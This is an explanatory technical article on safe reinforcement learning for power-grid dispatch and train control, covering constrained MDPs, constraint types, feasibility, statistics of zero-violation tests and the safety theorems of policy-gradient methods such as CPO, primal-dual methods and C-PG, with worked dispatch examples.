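# Safe reinforcement learning for constrained control: what safe policy gradients guarantee in power-grid and rail operations

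## Constrained decision problems and what a safety guarantee can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a system by trying actions, receiving a numerical score, and shifting towards the actions that scored well. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the program should respect while it learns, after it has learned, or both. Power grids and railways are natural applications because both require constant decisions under uncertainty, and a wrong decision can wreck equipment or kill people.

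Much of reinforcement learning's appeal for grids is speed. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, point out that grid operation requires much more computation because of renewable generation and storage, while a trained neural network produces an answer quickly. But ordinary reinforcement learning has no effective way to handle limits, so it can enter unsafe states both during and after training. Grid researchers therefore train almost entirely in simulators, and Su and colleagues find learning on real equipment mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

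### Two controllers and their limits

Constrained decision problems usually start from the Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions. At each step, the controller takes an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. The controller's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one complete run, and the return is its total reward, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

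*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a grid operator scheduling 54 generators on a standard test network of 118 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect. The operator makes a decision every half hour for a day, so an episode has 48 steps. The state includes demand, generator status and network conditions. An action is a list of 108 numbers, a mix of on-off choices and output levels. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, so the cheapest day scores highest.

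For a train controller, the state is the train's position and speed, the speed limits ahead, and the distance to the train in front. The action is how hard to pull or brake, and the reward might fall with every kilowatt-hour used and every second of delay.

Neither reward includes the safety limits, which are specified separately. On the grid, line loading (the flow on a transmission line divided by the line's thermal limit) should not exceed 1. Voltage at each bus should stay within a band around its nominal value, for example 5% either side. Generation has to match demand plus losses at every moment (power balance). The train has a speed limit at each point of the route and needs enough separation from the train ahead to stop in time.

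Limits on the action itself are easy to enforce. If a generator cannot exceed 200 MW, the program excludes higher outputs from the available actions. According to Su and colleagues, the difficulty lies in enforcing limits on the next state. Whether a set of generator outputs overloads a line three buses away depends on nonlinear physics, and the controller has to predict this correctly before it acts.

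### The policy gradient

A policy-gradient method gives the policy a vector of adjustable parameters $\theta$, typically the weights of a neural network, and improves them in small steps. Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected return. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla J(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Bui, Das and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications*, give the gradient as a sum over states and actions. Written as an average, and up to a constant that the step size absorbs, it is

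$$\nabla J(\theta) \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\, Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \,\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states the system passes through and the actions the policy picks in them, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The formula averages these directions, weighting each by the expected return of its action.

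Suppose the train policy, at some point on a downhill stretch, coasts half the time and applies traction the other half. If the train used less energy and still arrived on time in the runs where it coasted, the update makes coasting a little more likely there. The same mechanism will make speeding more likely if speeding saves time and the score doesn't penalize it.

The formula contains no derivatives of the probabilities that the grid or the train moves from one state to another, because those probabilities do not depend on $\theta$. A program can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled episodes without knowing the physics. The estimate is noisy when there are few episodes, and popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) introduce some systematic error, or bias, to make learning steadier. Both the noise and the bias matter in proofs about safety.

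### Adding costs and budgets

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps all of this and adds a second kind of score. Pan and colleagues define it by the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward $r$, a list of costs $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the discount factor, a list of budgets $b_1, \dots, b_k$, the distribution of starting states and the episode length $T$. The reward return and the cost returns have the same form:

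$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}\big], \qquad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_{i,0} + \gamma c_{i,1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} c_{i,T-1}\big].$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_{i,t}$ is the $i$-th cost at that step, and the average is over episodes run under the policy $\pi$. The problem is to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_{c_i}(\pi) \le b_i$ for every $i$. A policy that meets every budget is feasible. In the generator task, one cost measures line overloads and the other measures shortfalls in reserve, the spare capacity an operator keeps for surprises. Since a cost return is defined in the same way as a reward return, the policy-gradient formula works for it too, with costs in place of rewards.

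People sometimes handle safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward, and this can work. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping below a set height. Ordinary PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method when the penalty had the right weight, but they could offer no way to choose that weight in advance. An engineer can state a budget instead, and the algorithm can then search for the right weight by adjusting Lagrange multipliers, which are weights on the costs.

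The formal definition has some consequences that an operator might not expect. Discounting makes later violations count less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a day of half-hour steps starting at midnight, an overload at six in the evening uses only about 70% as much of the budget as the same overload at midnight. The best policy may also be random. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) cites Eitan Altman's classic result that the best policy in a finite CMDP needs to depend only on the current state, but may have to choose actions at random. Suppose cheap dispatch causes two overloaded steps a day, expensive dispatch causes none, and the budget is one. The best policy then mixes the two at random so that overloads average one step a day. An average budget permits this, though few control rooms would want to decide at random whether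 to overload a transmission line.

### Three kinds of constraint

The budget above is an expected-cost constraint, which limits the total cost averaged over many episodes, so any single episode may exceed it. A probability constraint limits the chance that an episode contains any violation. A hard constraint must hold at every step of every episode. Bui and colleagues call a problem with hard constraints a state-wise CMDP.

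The four imaginary grid policies below illustrate the difference. Each is checked against an average budget of one overloaded step per day, a probability limit that allows overloads on at most 10% of days, and a hard limit of no overloads.

| Overloads under the policy | Average per day | Days with any overload | Average budget | Probability limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, on one day in ten | 1 | 10% | met | met | broken |
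| One step, every day | 1 | 100% | met | broken | broken |
| Twenty steps, on one day in ten | 2 | 10% | broken | met | broken |
| None | 0 | 0% | met | met | met |

The policy in the top row meets its average budget but still overloads a line for five hours on one day in ten. Meeting the budget on average does not prevent the line from tripping in the second hour of an overload. The middle rows show that a policy can satisfy either an average budget or a probability limit while violating the other.

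There is a bridge between the two, and it runs one way. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who compare seven formulations, give the short proof. The chance that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of the chances that each step is unsafe, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

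So an operator who wants overloads on at most 10% of days can guarantee this with an average budget of 0.1 overloaded steps per day. That budget can be stricter than necessary. It rules out the top policy in the table, which averages one overloaded step per day but still meets the 10% limit. With a budget of one, the inequality proves only that the probability of an overload on a given day is at most 100%.

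Time averages mislead in a similar way. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) shows that a policy must be safe for the required share of the time, on average, to keep whole episodes safe with that probability, but that this is not sufficient. The policy with one overloaded step every day is safe for 47 of its 48 daily steps, or 98% of the time, but never completes a day without an overload.

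Researchers often train on averages partly for practical reasons. Mestres and colleagues prove that a policy gradient also exists for probability constraints, but when they scored each episode simply as safe or unsafe, learning tended to stall, possibly because so few episodes carried any information. They went back to a cumulative cost, scaled so that meeting the cost budget also meets the probability limit, up to a small error from discounting.

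Some formulations fall in between. One, described by Wachi and colleagues, requires each episode's total to stay within budget with certainty, and the ten-overload day would violate this constraint. Another, conditional value at risk, limits the average over only the worst cases. For the top policy in the table, the worst tenth of days average ten overloaded steps.

Whether a constraint should hold on average or at every instant depends on the physics and the operating rules. Su and colleagues accept average constraints for storage scheduling and for voltage and line limits that operators may allow to be exceeded briefly, but they hold that most grid limits apply at every instant. Train speed limits and separation clearly must hold at every instant.

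### Obeying the limits now and later

A controller can satisfy a hard limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking it later. Suppose a train is running at the limit of 40 metres per second. A kilometre ahead the limit drops to 20, and the brakes can slow the train by at most half a metre per second each second. The train needs 1,200 metres to slow to 20, so it will enter the slower section at more than 24 metres per second whatever the controller does.

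This train's state is not persistently feasible. A persistently feasible state obeys the limits now and leaves a way to obey them at every later step. Grids have the same problem. If demand is about to rise by 300 MW, the running generators can add only 200 MW in that time and no other plant can start soon enough, then supply meets demand now but will soon fall short unless someone cuts customers off.

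Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use road vehicles to develop the theory in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their car-following example, a rule that only requires a positive gap at the next time step lets a car go far too fast. The car keeps satisfying the rule until a collision is inevitable. A safety filter, which replaces unsafe actions before they reach the system, can therefore approve every action and still allow a crash if it looks only one step ahead.

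A policy can fail to find a safe continuation even when one exists. Yang and colleagues trained a policy for emergency braking, and after 50 training steps it drove the vehicle from a recoverable state into an unrecoverable one. After 10,000 steps it kept the vehicle within the limits from a similar starting state. The set of states from which a policy stays safe therefore tends to grow during training, towards the set from which at least one policy could stay safe. That larger set is hard to compute. Exact methods scale badly with the size of the system, and neural-network approximations often lack formal guarantees, which is a concern for a power or rail network with hundreds of state variables.

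### When a guarantee holds, and what it assumes

People use "safe" for three very different guarantees. The guarantee can cover every policy the algorithm tries during training, only the final policy, or the final policy under conditions that differ from those in training.

Wachi and colleagues tabulate algorithms by their proven safety guarantees. Among those that learn by interacting with the system under an expected-cost constraint, only one has a guarantee during training. Several have a guarantee after convergence, and the widely used PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with Lagrange multipliers, has neither. Most of the algorithms they list for hard constraints do have a guarantee during training. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that such guarantees typically require extra assumptions, for instance that the system's dynamics are mild or that a safe policy is available to start from.

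Most grid and rail work trains policies in a simulator, where an overload harms nobody, so the safety of the final policy matters most. Safety during training becomes essential when the controller keeps learning on the real network.

Mestres and colleagues prove one of the stronger training-time guarantees. If the initial policy is safe, then with high probability no policy visited during training violates its constraint by more than a margin. This margin is the bias in the estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of episodes grows. If the initial policy is unsafe, the violation decays towards the margin. The constraint is itself an average or a probability, so individual training episodes can still contain violations even when every policy satisfies it.

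The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions. With exact gradients and suitably small steps, an ideal version of the method that starts feasible stays feasible without any margin. With sampled gradients, the theorem requires a minimum number of episodes per update. For a small network of 10,000 parameters, that minimum is about 160 million if every sampled quantity lies between −1 and 1, the sampling tolerance is 0.05, and the allowed chance of failure is one in ten thousand per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet this condition and that they have no tight figures for the bias. They also report that their robots were safer in practice than the theorem guarantees, which is encouraging but does not prove a stronger guarantee.

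Other guarantees depend on a correct model of the system. Shields and filters that predict the effect of an action are only as good as their predictions, and one that uses an outdated line rating will approve the wrong actions. All of these guarantees also assume that a feasible policy exists. Many theorems need the stronger Slater condition, under which some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin.

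Su and colleagues warn that a limit that holds in theory may fail in deployment, because simulators differ from real grids and because weather and demand are hard to predict. Pan and colleagues measured a mild version of this problem in their simulator by testing the same PPO-Lagrangian policy under three conditions. Its thermal overload rate was 6% under the conditions it was trained for, 16% when line ratings were cut to 85% of their normal value, and 9% when demand was raised by 15% instead.

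### What zero violations proves

Many experiments end with a happier number: no violations at all. That is evidence, but often weaker than it looks. Medical researchers know the problem well, since a small trial of a new drug may see no serious side effects simply because it is small. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact calculation. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives the 95% upper limit on the rate:

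$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 20 episodes without a violation, the upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 13.9%. A controller that violates its constraints on one day in eight could therefore still complete 20 test days without a violation. For larger samples the limit is close to $3/n$, the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples above 30. After 100 clean episodes, the limit is about 3%. To show with the same confidence that violations happen on fewer than one day in ten years, a tester needs roughly 11,000 clean days.

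In the PowerZooJax results, for example, PPO-Lagrangian recorded no reserve shortfalls in the ordinary test or either stress test. Pan and colleagues ran 10 to 50 evaluation episodes per trained policy, depending on the task. For a single policy, 50 days without a shortfall are compatible with a true shortfall rate of up to 5.8% of days, and 10 such days with a rate of up to 26%.

The count also has to be accurate. The 48 half-hours of one day are not 48 independent trials, since a hot afternoon strains the same lines for hours. Running a deterministic train simulation 50 times on the same timetable only repeats one result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the question of how thorough the detection was, which also applies here, because a simulator that checks line loading every half hour misses a ten-minute overload between checks. Even a perfect count applies only to the conditions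 tested.

### Four questions for any safety claim

Readers can assess a claim that a learned controller is safe by asking which constraint it satisfies, when the constraint holds, under which assumptions, and how the experimenters measured it. The PPO-Lagrangian grid operator was trained to meet an average budget, but Pan and colleagues judged it against a hard limit of no overloads and no reserve shortfalls. Their evidence covers only the final policies, and no theorem supports it. They used a simplified, linear network model and tested the policies from five training runs on simulated days held back from training. The operator met the hard limit on reserves but not on overloads.

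## Policy gradients with constraints, and what their theorems prove

Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, several policy-gradient methods have safety theorems. Some of these theorems apply to every policy produced during training, and others only to the final one. Nearly all concern a budget that must be met on average, and their assumptions exclude cases that matter to grid and rail operators.

### Small steps with a bounded violation

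Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is the usual starting point. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Constrained Policy Optimization* as the first general-purpose method for constrained reinforcement learning to guarantee that the constraints are nearly satisfied at every update, including for neural network policies.

Their problem was to predict the cost of a new policy using only data from the old one. Write $A_c(s,a)$ for the cost advantage, which is the extra cost to expect if the controller takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and then goes back to its current policy. For a current policy $\pi_k$ and a new policy $\pi$, an exact identity holds:

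$$J_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi,\; a \sim \pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

The average on the right runs over states that the new policy visits, but nobody has run that policy yet, so CPO averages over states that the old policy visited. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a recent descendant of CPO, makes the same substitution and points out that it gives the correct value and gradient at $\pi_k$. The approximation gets worse as the two policies move apart. For example, a new dispatch rule that loads different lines will take the grid into states that the old rule never reached.

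CPO therefore limits the size of the step. Each update solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le b, \qquad D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

where $A_r$ is the reward advantage and both averages use old states and new actions. $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. The policies within distance $\delta$ form the trust region. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy satisfies

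$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. As long as each update's optimisation problem has a solution, the excess does not build up from one update to the next, because every update uses the original budget.

The bound is often too loose to use. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, with a cost of at most 1 per step. The bound then permits a cost return 140 above the budget, although no policy at all can have a cost return above 100. To bring the permitted excess down to 1 with the same $\epsilon_c$, the engineer would have to make $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller. (In practice $\epsilon_c$ shrinks with the step as well, which helps.)

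Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update, with a penalty on the divergence, that would satisfy the constraint exactly. They set it aside because its steps become very small when $\gamma$ is close to 1. CPO therefore has a weaker guarantee, and practical implementations weaken it further. They usually replace the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one, as *TRC* (2023) describes. They also estimate the advantages from a limited number of episodes, and the bound doesn't account for the resulting error. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which develops a related method, warns that approximation errors can push an update over its limits. That method shrinks each step until the constraints hold according to estimates. If no acceptable step exists, it takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

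### Putting a price on violations

Most later work uses Lagrange multipliers instead. Subtract from the return a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for every unit of cost above the budget:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big).$$

If a policy is over budget, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. If it is within budget, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $J_r$. Solving the constrained problem is therefore the same as solving $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda)$. A solution is called a saddle point if changing $\pi$ alone cannot raise $L$ and changing $\lambda$ alone cannot lower it.

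Primal-dual methods look for a saddle point by alternating two steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(\nabla J_r - \lambda \nabla J_c\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - b)\big).$$

The first update is an ordinary policy gradient with reward $r - \lambda c$. The second raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the policy is over budget and lowers it otherwise, at a rate set by $\alpha$. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier.

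The earlier dispatch example shows what can go wrong. Cheap dispatch causes two overloaded steps a day, expensive dispatch causes none, and the operator's budget is one. Suppose cheap dispatch saves \$10,000 a day, and let $x$ be the probability of choosing it. In thousands of dollars, $L = 10x - \lambda(2x - 1)$. The best policy has $x = 0.5$, and the correct price is $\lambda = 5$. Suppose learning starts at $x = 0.5$ with a price of 3, which is too low, and uses $\eta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 5$.

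The gradient for $x$ is $10 - 2\lambda = 4$, so $x$ rises to 0.7. The policy now causes 1.4 overloads a day, which is 0.4 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises by $5 \times 0.4 = 2$, to 5. This is the correct value, but the policy is still over budget, so the next update raises $\lambda$ to 7.

| Update | Price before | Probability of cheap dispatch | Overloads per day | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
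| 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3 |

After six updates everything is back where it began, and the cycle repeats forever. Smaller steps make the cycle longer but do not damp it.

When the multiplier is at its correct value, the penalty for the two overloads exactly equals the saving from cheap dispatch. Every value of $x$ then scores the same, so the gradient does not move the policy towards 0.5. A fixed penalty therefore cannot replace the multiplier here. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, point out more generally that optimising with one fixed multiplier is usually not equivalent to solving the constrained problem.

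### When a suitable price exists

The dual problem reverses the order of optimization, choosing the multiplier $\lambda$ first and then the policy that maximizes $L(\pi, \lambda)$. Its value, $\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$, is never below that of the original problem, and the difference is the duality gap. If there is a gap, no multiplier leads to the constrained optimum.

Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that CMDPs have no duality gap under two assumptions. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) lists these as the Slater condition and a policy class that includes every stochastic policy.

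The result is surprising because the return, as a function of the policy, has many hills and valleys. But a policy can also be described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. The reward and the costs are both linear in these frequencies, and any blend of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable. For finite systems, the problem becomes a linear programme. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds its proofs on this reformulation.

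A neural network of fixed size can represent only some policies, so the second assumption fails and there can be a duality gap. Montenegro and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming directly that a saddle point exists.

The Slater condition also limits how high the price has to go. Suppose some policy $\bar\pi$ stays below the budget by a margin $\xi > 0$. At a saddle point $(\pi^*, \lambda^*)$, switching to $\bar\pi$ cannot raise $L$, so

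$$J_r(\pi^*) \ge J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^* \xi, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the dispatch example, the expensive option has a margin of one overload and saves nothing, while the best mixture saves 5. The bound is $5/1 = 5$, which equals the correct multiplier. Tran and colleagues use the general version, $H/\xi$, for an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm keeps the multipliers inside a range based on this bound.

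### A zero budget leaves no margin

An engineer who wants no overloads might count them and set the budget to zero. The count is never negative, so $J_c(\pi) \ge 0$ for every policy. The Slater condition requires a policy with $J_c(\pi) \le -\xi$, which is impossible here. Theorems that assume the condition therefore do not apply to a hard constraint written this way, however safe the available policies are.

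With a zero budget, the Slater condition fails, and the multiplier never decreases because each update adds a nonnegative number. In finite problems some finite multiplier still works, because linear programmes do not need the Slater condition, but the condition's bound on its size no longer applies. With continuous actions, there may be no finite multiplier that works. Suppose an operator earns \$1 for every megawatt above a line's limit, and the cost is the square of the overload. With multiplier $\lambda$, the most profitable overload is $1/(2\lambda)$ megawatts, which is 0.005 megawatts when $\lambda = 100$ and above zero for every finite $\lambda$.

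If some policy never overloads a line, a small positive overload budget restores Slater's condition, but the margin is only as large as the budget. For a 48-step day with rewards between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.1 overloads allows multipliers up to 480, and a budget of 0.001 allows them up to 48,000. With multipliers that large, the overload penalty outweighs the reward and the gradient estimates become very noisy.

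Another option is a signed cost, such as line loading minus 1, which is negative whenever the line is below its limit. This also restores the margin, but it lets a lightly loaded night offset an overloaded afternoon. Barrier methods instead keep training strictly inside the limits, which requires a safe starting policy.

### The policy that training ends with

Averaged over the six updates in the table, the probability of cheap dispatch is 0.5 and there is one overload a day. This average is optimal, even though the updates never converge. Older theorems for primal-dual methods rely on such averaging to guarantee the performance of a mixture policy, which runs a policy chosen at random from those visited during training.

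Lu and colleagues say few people deploy such a mixture because it requires storing every policy from training and its constraint guarantee holds only on average over the random pick. In the example, an operator who draws one policy and keeps it has a one in three chance of getting 1.4 overloads a day. Practitioners usually deploy the last iterate, the policy that training ends with, and the older theorems do not cover it. Someone who stopped training after the second update would have a policy 40% over budget.

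Since about 2022, researchers have been proving theorems for the last iterate itself. Montenegro and colleagues do so for a method called C-PG, which changes the Lagrangian by one term:

$$L_\omega(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big) + \frac{\omega}{2}\lambda^2.$$

Minimizing $L_\omega$ over $\lambda$ now penalizes large multipliers. The multiplier update becomes $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \alpha(J_c - b - \omega\lambda))$, with an upper cap on the multipliers. In the dispatch example, $\omega = 0.02$ is enough to turn the endless loop into a spiral, with each turn about a quarter smaller than the last. The spiral settles at the correct multiplier of 5, but there $J_c - b = \omega\lambda = 0.1$, so the policy is permanently over budget by 0.1 overloads a day.

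The theorem for C-PG contains the same trade-off. Write $(\cdot)^+$ for the amount by which a quantity exceeds zero. Once training has brought its measure of progress below $\epsilon$, the current policy $\pi_K$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_K)\big] \le \epsilon + \frac{\omega}{2}\|\lambda^*\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(J_c(\pi_K) - b)^+\big] \le 4\epsilon + \omega\|\lambda^*\|.$$

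The second inequality holds for each constraint separately, and $\|\lambda^*\|$ is the length of the vector of optimal Lagrange multipliers. The averages are over the randomness of training, so a single training run can do worse. For example, an expected excess of 0.01 allows one run in ten to exceed a constraint's limit by 0.1.

$\omega$ has to shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the original problem. When gradients are estimated from samples, the number of samples grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-6}$ in the worst case, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many. This rate does not depend on the number of states or actions, which matters for a network with hundreds of continuous variables. The method also handles several constraints at once.

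The main assumption, gradient domination, is that the gradient of the Lagrangian can be small only where the policy is close to the best one for the current Lagrange multipliers. This rules out getting stuck at a poor local optimum. The weak form of the assumption allows some departure from this condition, but adds a fixed error that more training does not remove. Engineers rarely know how large that error is for a neural network controlling a real grid.

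#### Tightening the budget

Since the theorem says how far over budget the last policy may be, an engineer can subtract that amount in advance. Montenegro and colleagues suggest training with

$$b' \approx b - 4\epsilon - \omega\|\lambda^*\|,$$

without changing the algorithm. In the dispatch example, a budget of 0.9 leads to a policy with exactly one overload a day.

"Zero violation" here refers only to the expected cost, so overloads can still occur. The correction depends on $\|\lambda^*\|$, which nobody knows beforehand, although the Slater condition gives an upper bound. Tightening does not help when the budget is zero, because $b'$ would be negative and no policy could meet it.

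Montenegro and colleagues trained with $\omega$ equal to 0, 0.0001 and 0.01 on a small linear control problem. The largest value led to the largest constraint violation, which shows the expected bias. Choosing $\omega$ therefore involves a tradeoff between how steady the policy is and how accurate it is.

### Other routes to a dependable last policy

The augmented Lagrangian of Lu and colleagues penalises the violation instead of the price. Written for costs, and leaving out a term that does not depend on the policy, each round maximises

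$$J_r(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\max\Big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - b + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big)\Big]^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier then moves by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(J_c - b)$, except that it never falls by more than half in one round. This keeps a comfortably satisfied constraint from wiping out its own price and starting a new swing.

In the dispatch example with $\beta = 10$ and a starting multiplier of 3, the excess over the budget is 0.2 overloads in the first round, then 0.1, then 0.05, and it keeps halving. The method neither loops nor leaves the permanent excess of C-PG, because the curvature of the penalty now makes a single policy optimal at the correct multiplier.

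But each round has to solve the policy problem almost completely, and to a tighter tolerance than the last. For tabular policies, which list a probability for each action in each state, Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within $\epsilon$ of optimal after about $\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations. They extend this result to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of features. For neural networks they offer only experiments, in which their method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on simulated robot tasks.

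A third approach, dual descent, also finds the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier before changing the multiplier. In the dispatch example, policies tie for best at the correct multiplier, so the solver could return any mixture of them. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness, which makes the best policy unique.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes two obstacles to this approach. The first is a coverage assumption in earlier proofs that an episode may begin in any state, which for a grid would include the middle of a blackout. The second is having to solve the inner problem repeatedly. The new method instead makes $K$ policy updates for each update of the Lagrange multiplier. With a good initial policy, the work grows as $\epsilon^{-(2 + 3/2^K)}$, which is $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ for $K = 1$ and approaches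 $\epsilon^{-2}$ as $K$ increases. With $K = 1$, the method is an ordinary primal-dual method with extra terms that stop it from oscillating.

The same paper lists caveats to rival results. It notes that an earlier version of C-PG relies on the coverage assumption and that its rate includes constants that may be unbounded. A rate such as $\epsilon^{-6}$ means little if its constant can be arbitrarily large. For general policies, the paper also notes a condition that log-linear policies do not satisfy.

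None of these results explains how the program learns what unfamiliar actions do. Tran and colleagues address this for problems with many states. Their method overestimates the value of poorly understood actions so that the program tries them and learns. In a linear CMDP, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features, the number of episodes needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In the tabular case, they reduce the number of episodes needed from about $\epsilon^{-14}$ to $\epsilon^{-6}$.

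The guarantee applies only to the policy at the end of training. During training, the algorithm deliberately tries unfamiliar actions, which is reasonable in a simulator but risky on a live network. The experiment is also synthetic, and an engineer would still have to find features in which a power grid's behaviour is close to linear.

The table compares the rates, leaving out logarithmic factors. The figure for C-PG is for the weakest form of gradient domination.

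| Method | Source | Work for error $\epsilon$ | Unit | Tenfold accuracy multiplies the work by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PG | Montenegro and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | sampled episodes | 1,000,000 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, tabular | Lu and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | gradient evaluations | 1,000,000 |
| Dual descent with an inner loop, tabular | Lu and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | gradient evaluations | 100 |
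| One policy update per price change, tabular | Lu and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ | gradient evaluations | about 3,200 |
| Learning with exploration, tabular | Tran and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | episodes | 1,000,000 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their units differ. One gradient evaluation in the tabular theory can require a great many episodes in practice. The rates all describe how the work grows, so an engineer can't use them to calculate how many simulated days a particular grid controller needs.

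### Switching off the noise

Policies for continuous actions usually add Gaussian noise to a computed action, because the program has to try nearby actions to learn which are better. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so every step has some chance of exceeding any hard limit.

Suppose the computed action keeps the flow on a line two standard deviations below the line's limit. The chance of an overload is then 2.3% per step, and if the noise is independent from step to step, about two thirds of 48-step days contain at least one overload. A margin of four standard deviations reduces this to about one day in 660, but the operator gives up a lot of line capacity. Clipping the action enforces limits on the action itself, such as a generator's maximum output, but not limits on what the action causes elsewhere.

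Montenegro and colleagues therefore train the policy with noise, then set the noise to zero before deploying it. One version of C-PG adds fresh noise to every action. The other adds noise to the policy's parameters at the start of each episode and then acts deterministically until the episode ends.

This changes the policy, so the guarantee needs a correction. Each return or cost return moves by at most $\ell\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\ell$ measures how sensitive the system is, and $d$ is the number of noisy quantities. $\sqrt{d}$ is about 10 when the noise is on a grid operator's 108 action values, and 100 when it is on a policy's 10,000 parameters. With action noise, however, $\ell$ grows with the length of the episode.

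In the theory, the noise $\sigma$ should shrink in proportion to the target error $\epsilon$, and the number of samples then grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$ in the worst case. A constant error still remains in the bound, because the noise is multiplied by the largest multiplier the algorithm allows, which grows as $\omega$ shrinks and cancels the reduction in noise. Reducing the noise faster than $\omega$ would remove the constant but require even more samples. Montenegro and colleagues acknowledge that such low noise may be impractical because it slows learning.

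The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. On the small linear control problem, the policies trained with action noise had lower costs once the noise was turned off, and consistently stayed within budget. On two simulated robots, a swimmer and a hopper, the difference in cost between the noisy and deterministic policies grew with the noise level, as the theory predicts. An intermediate noise level gave the best deterministic policy that met the budget.

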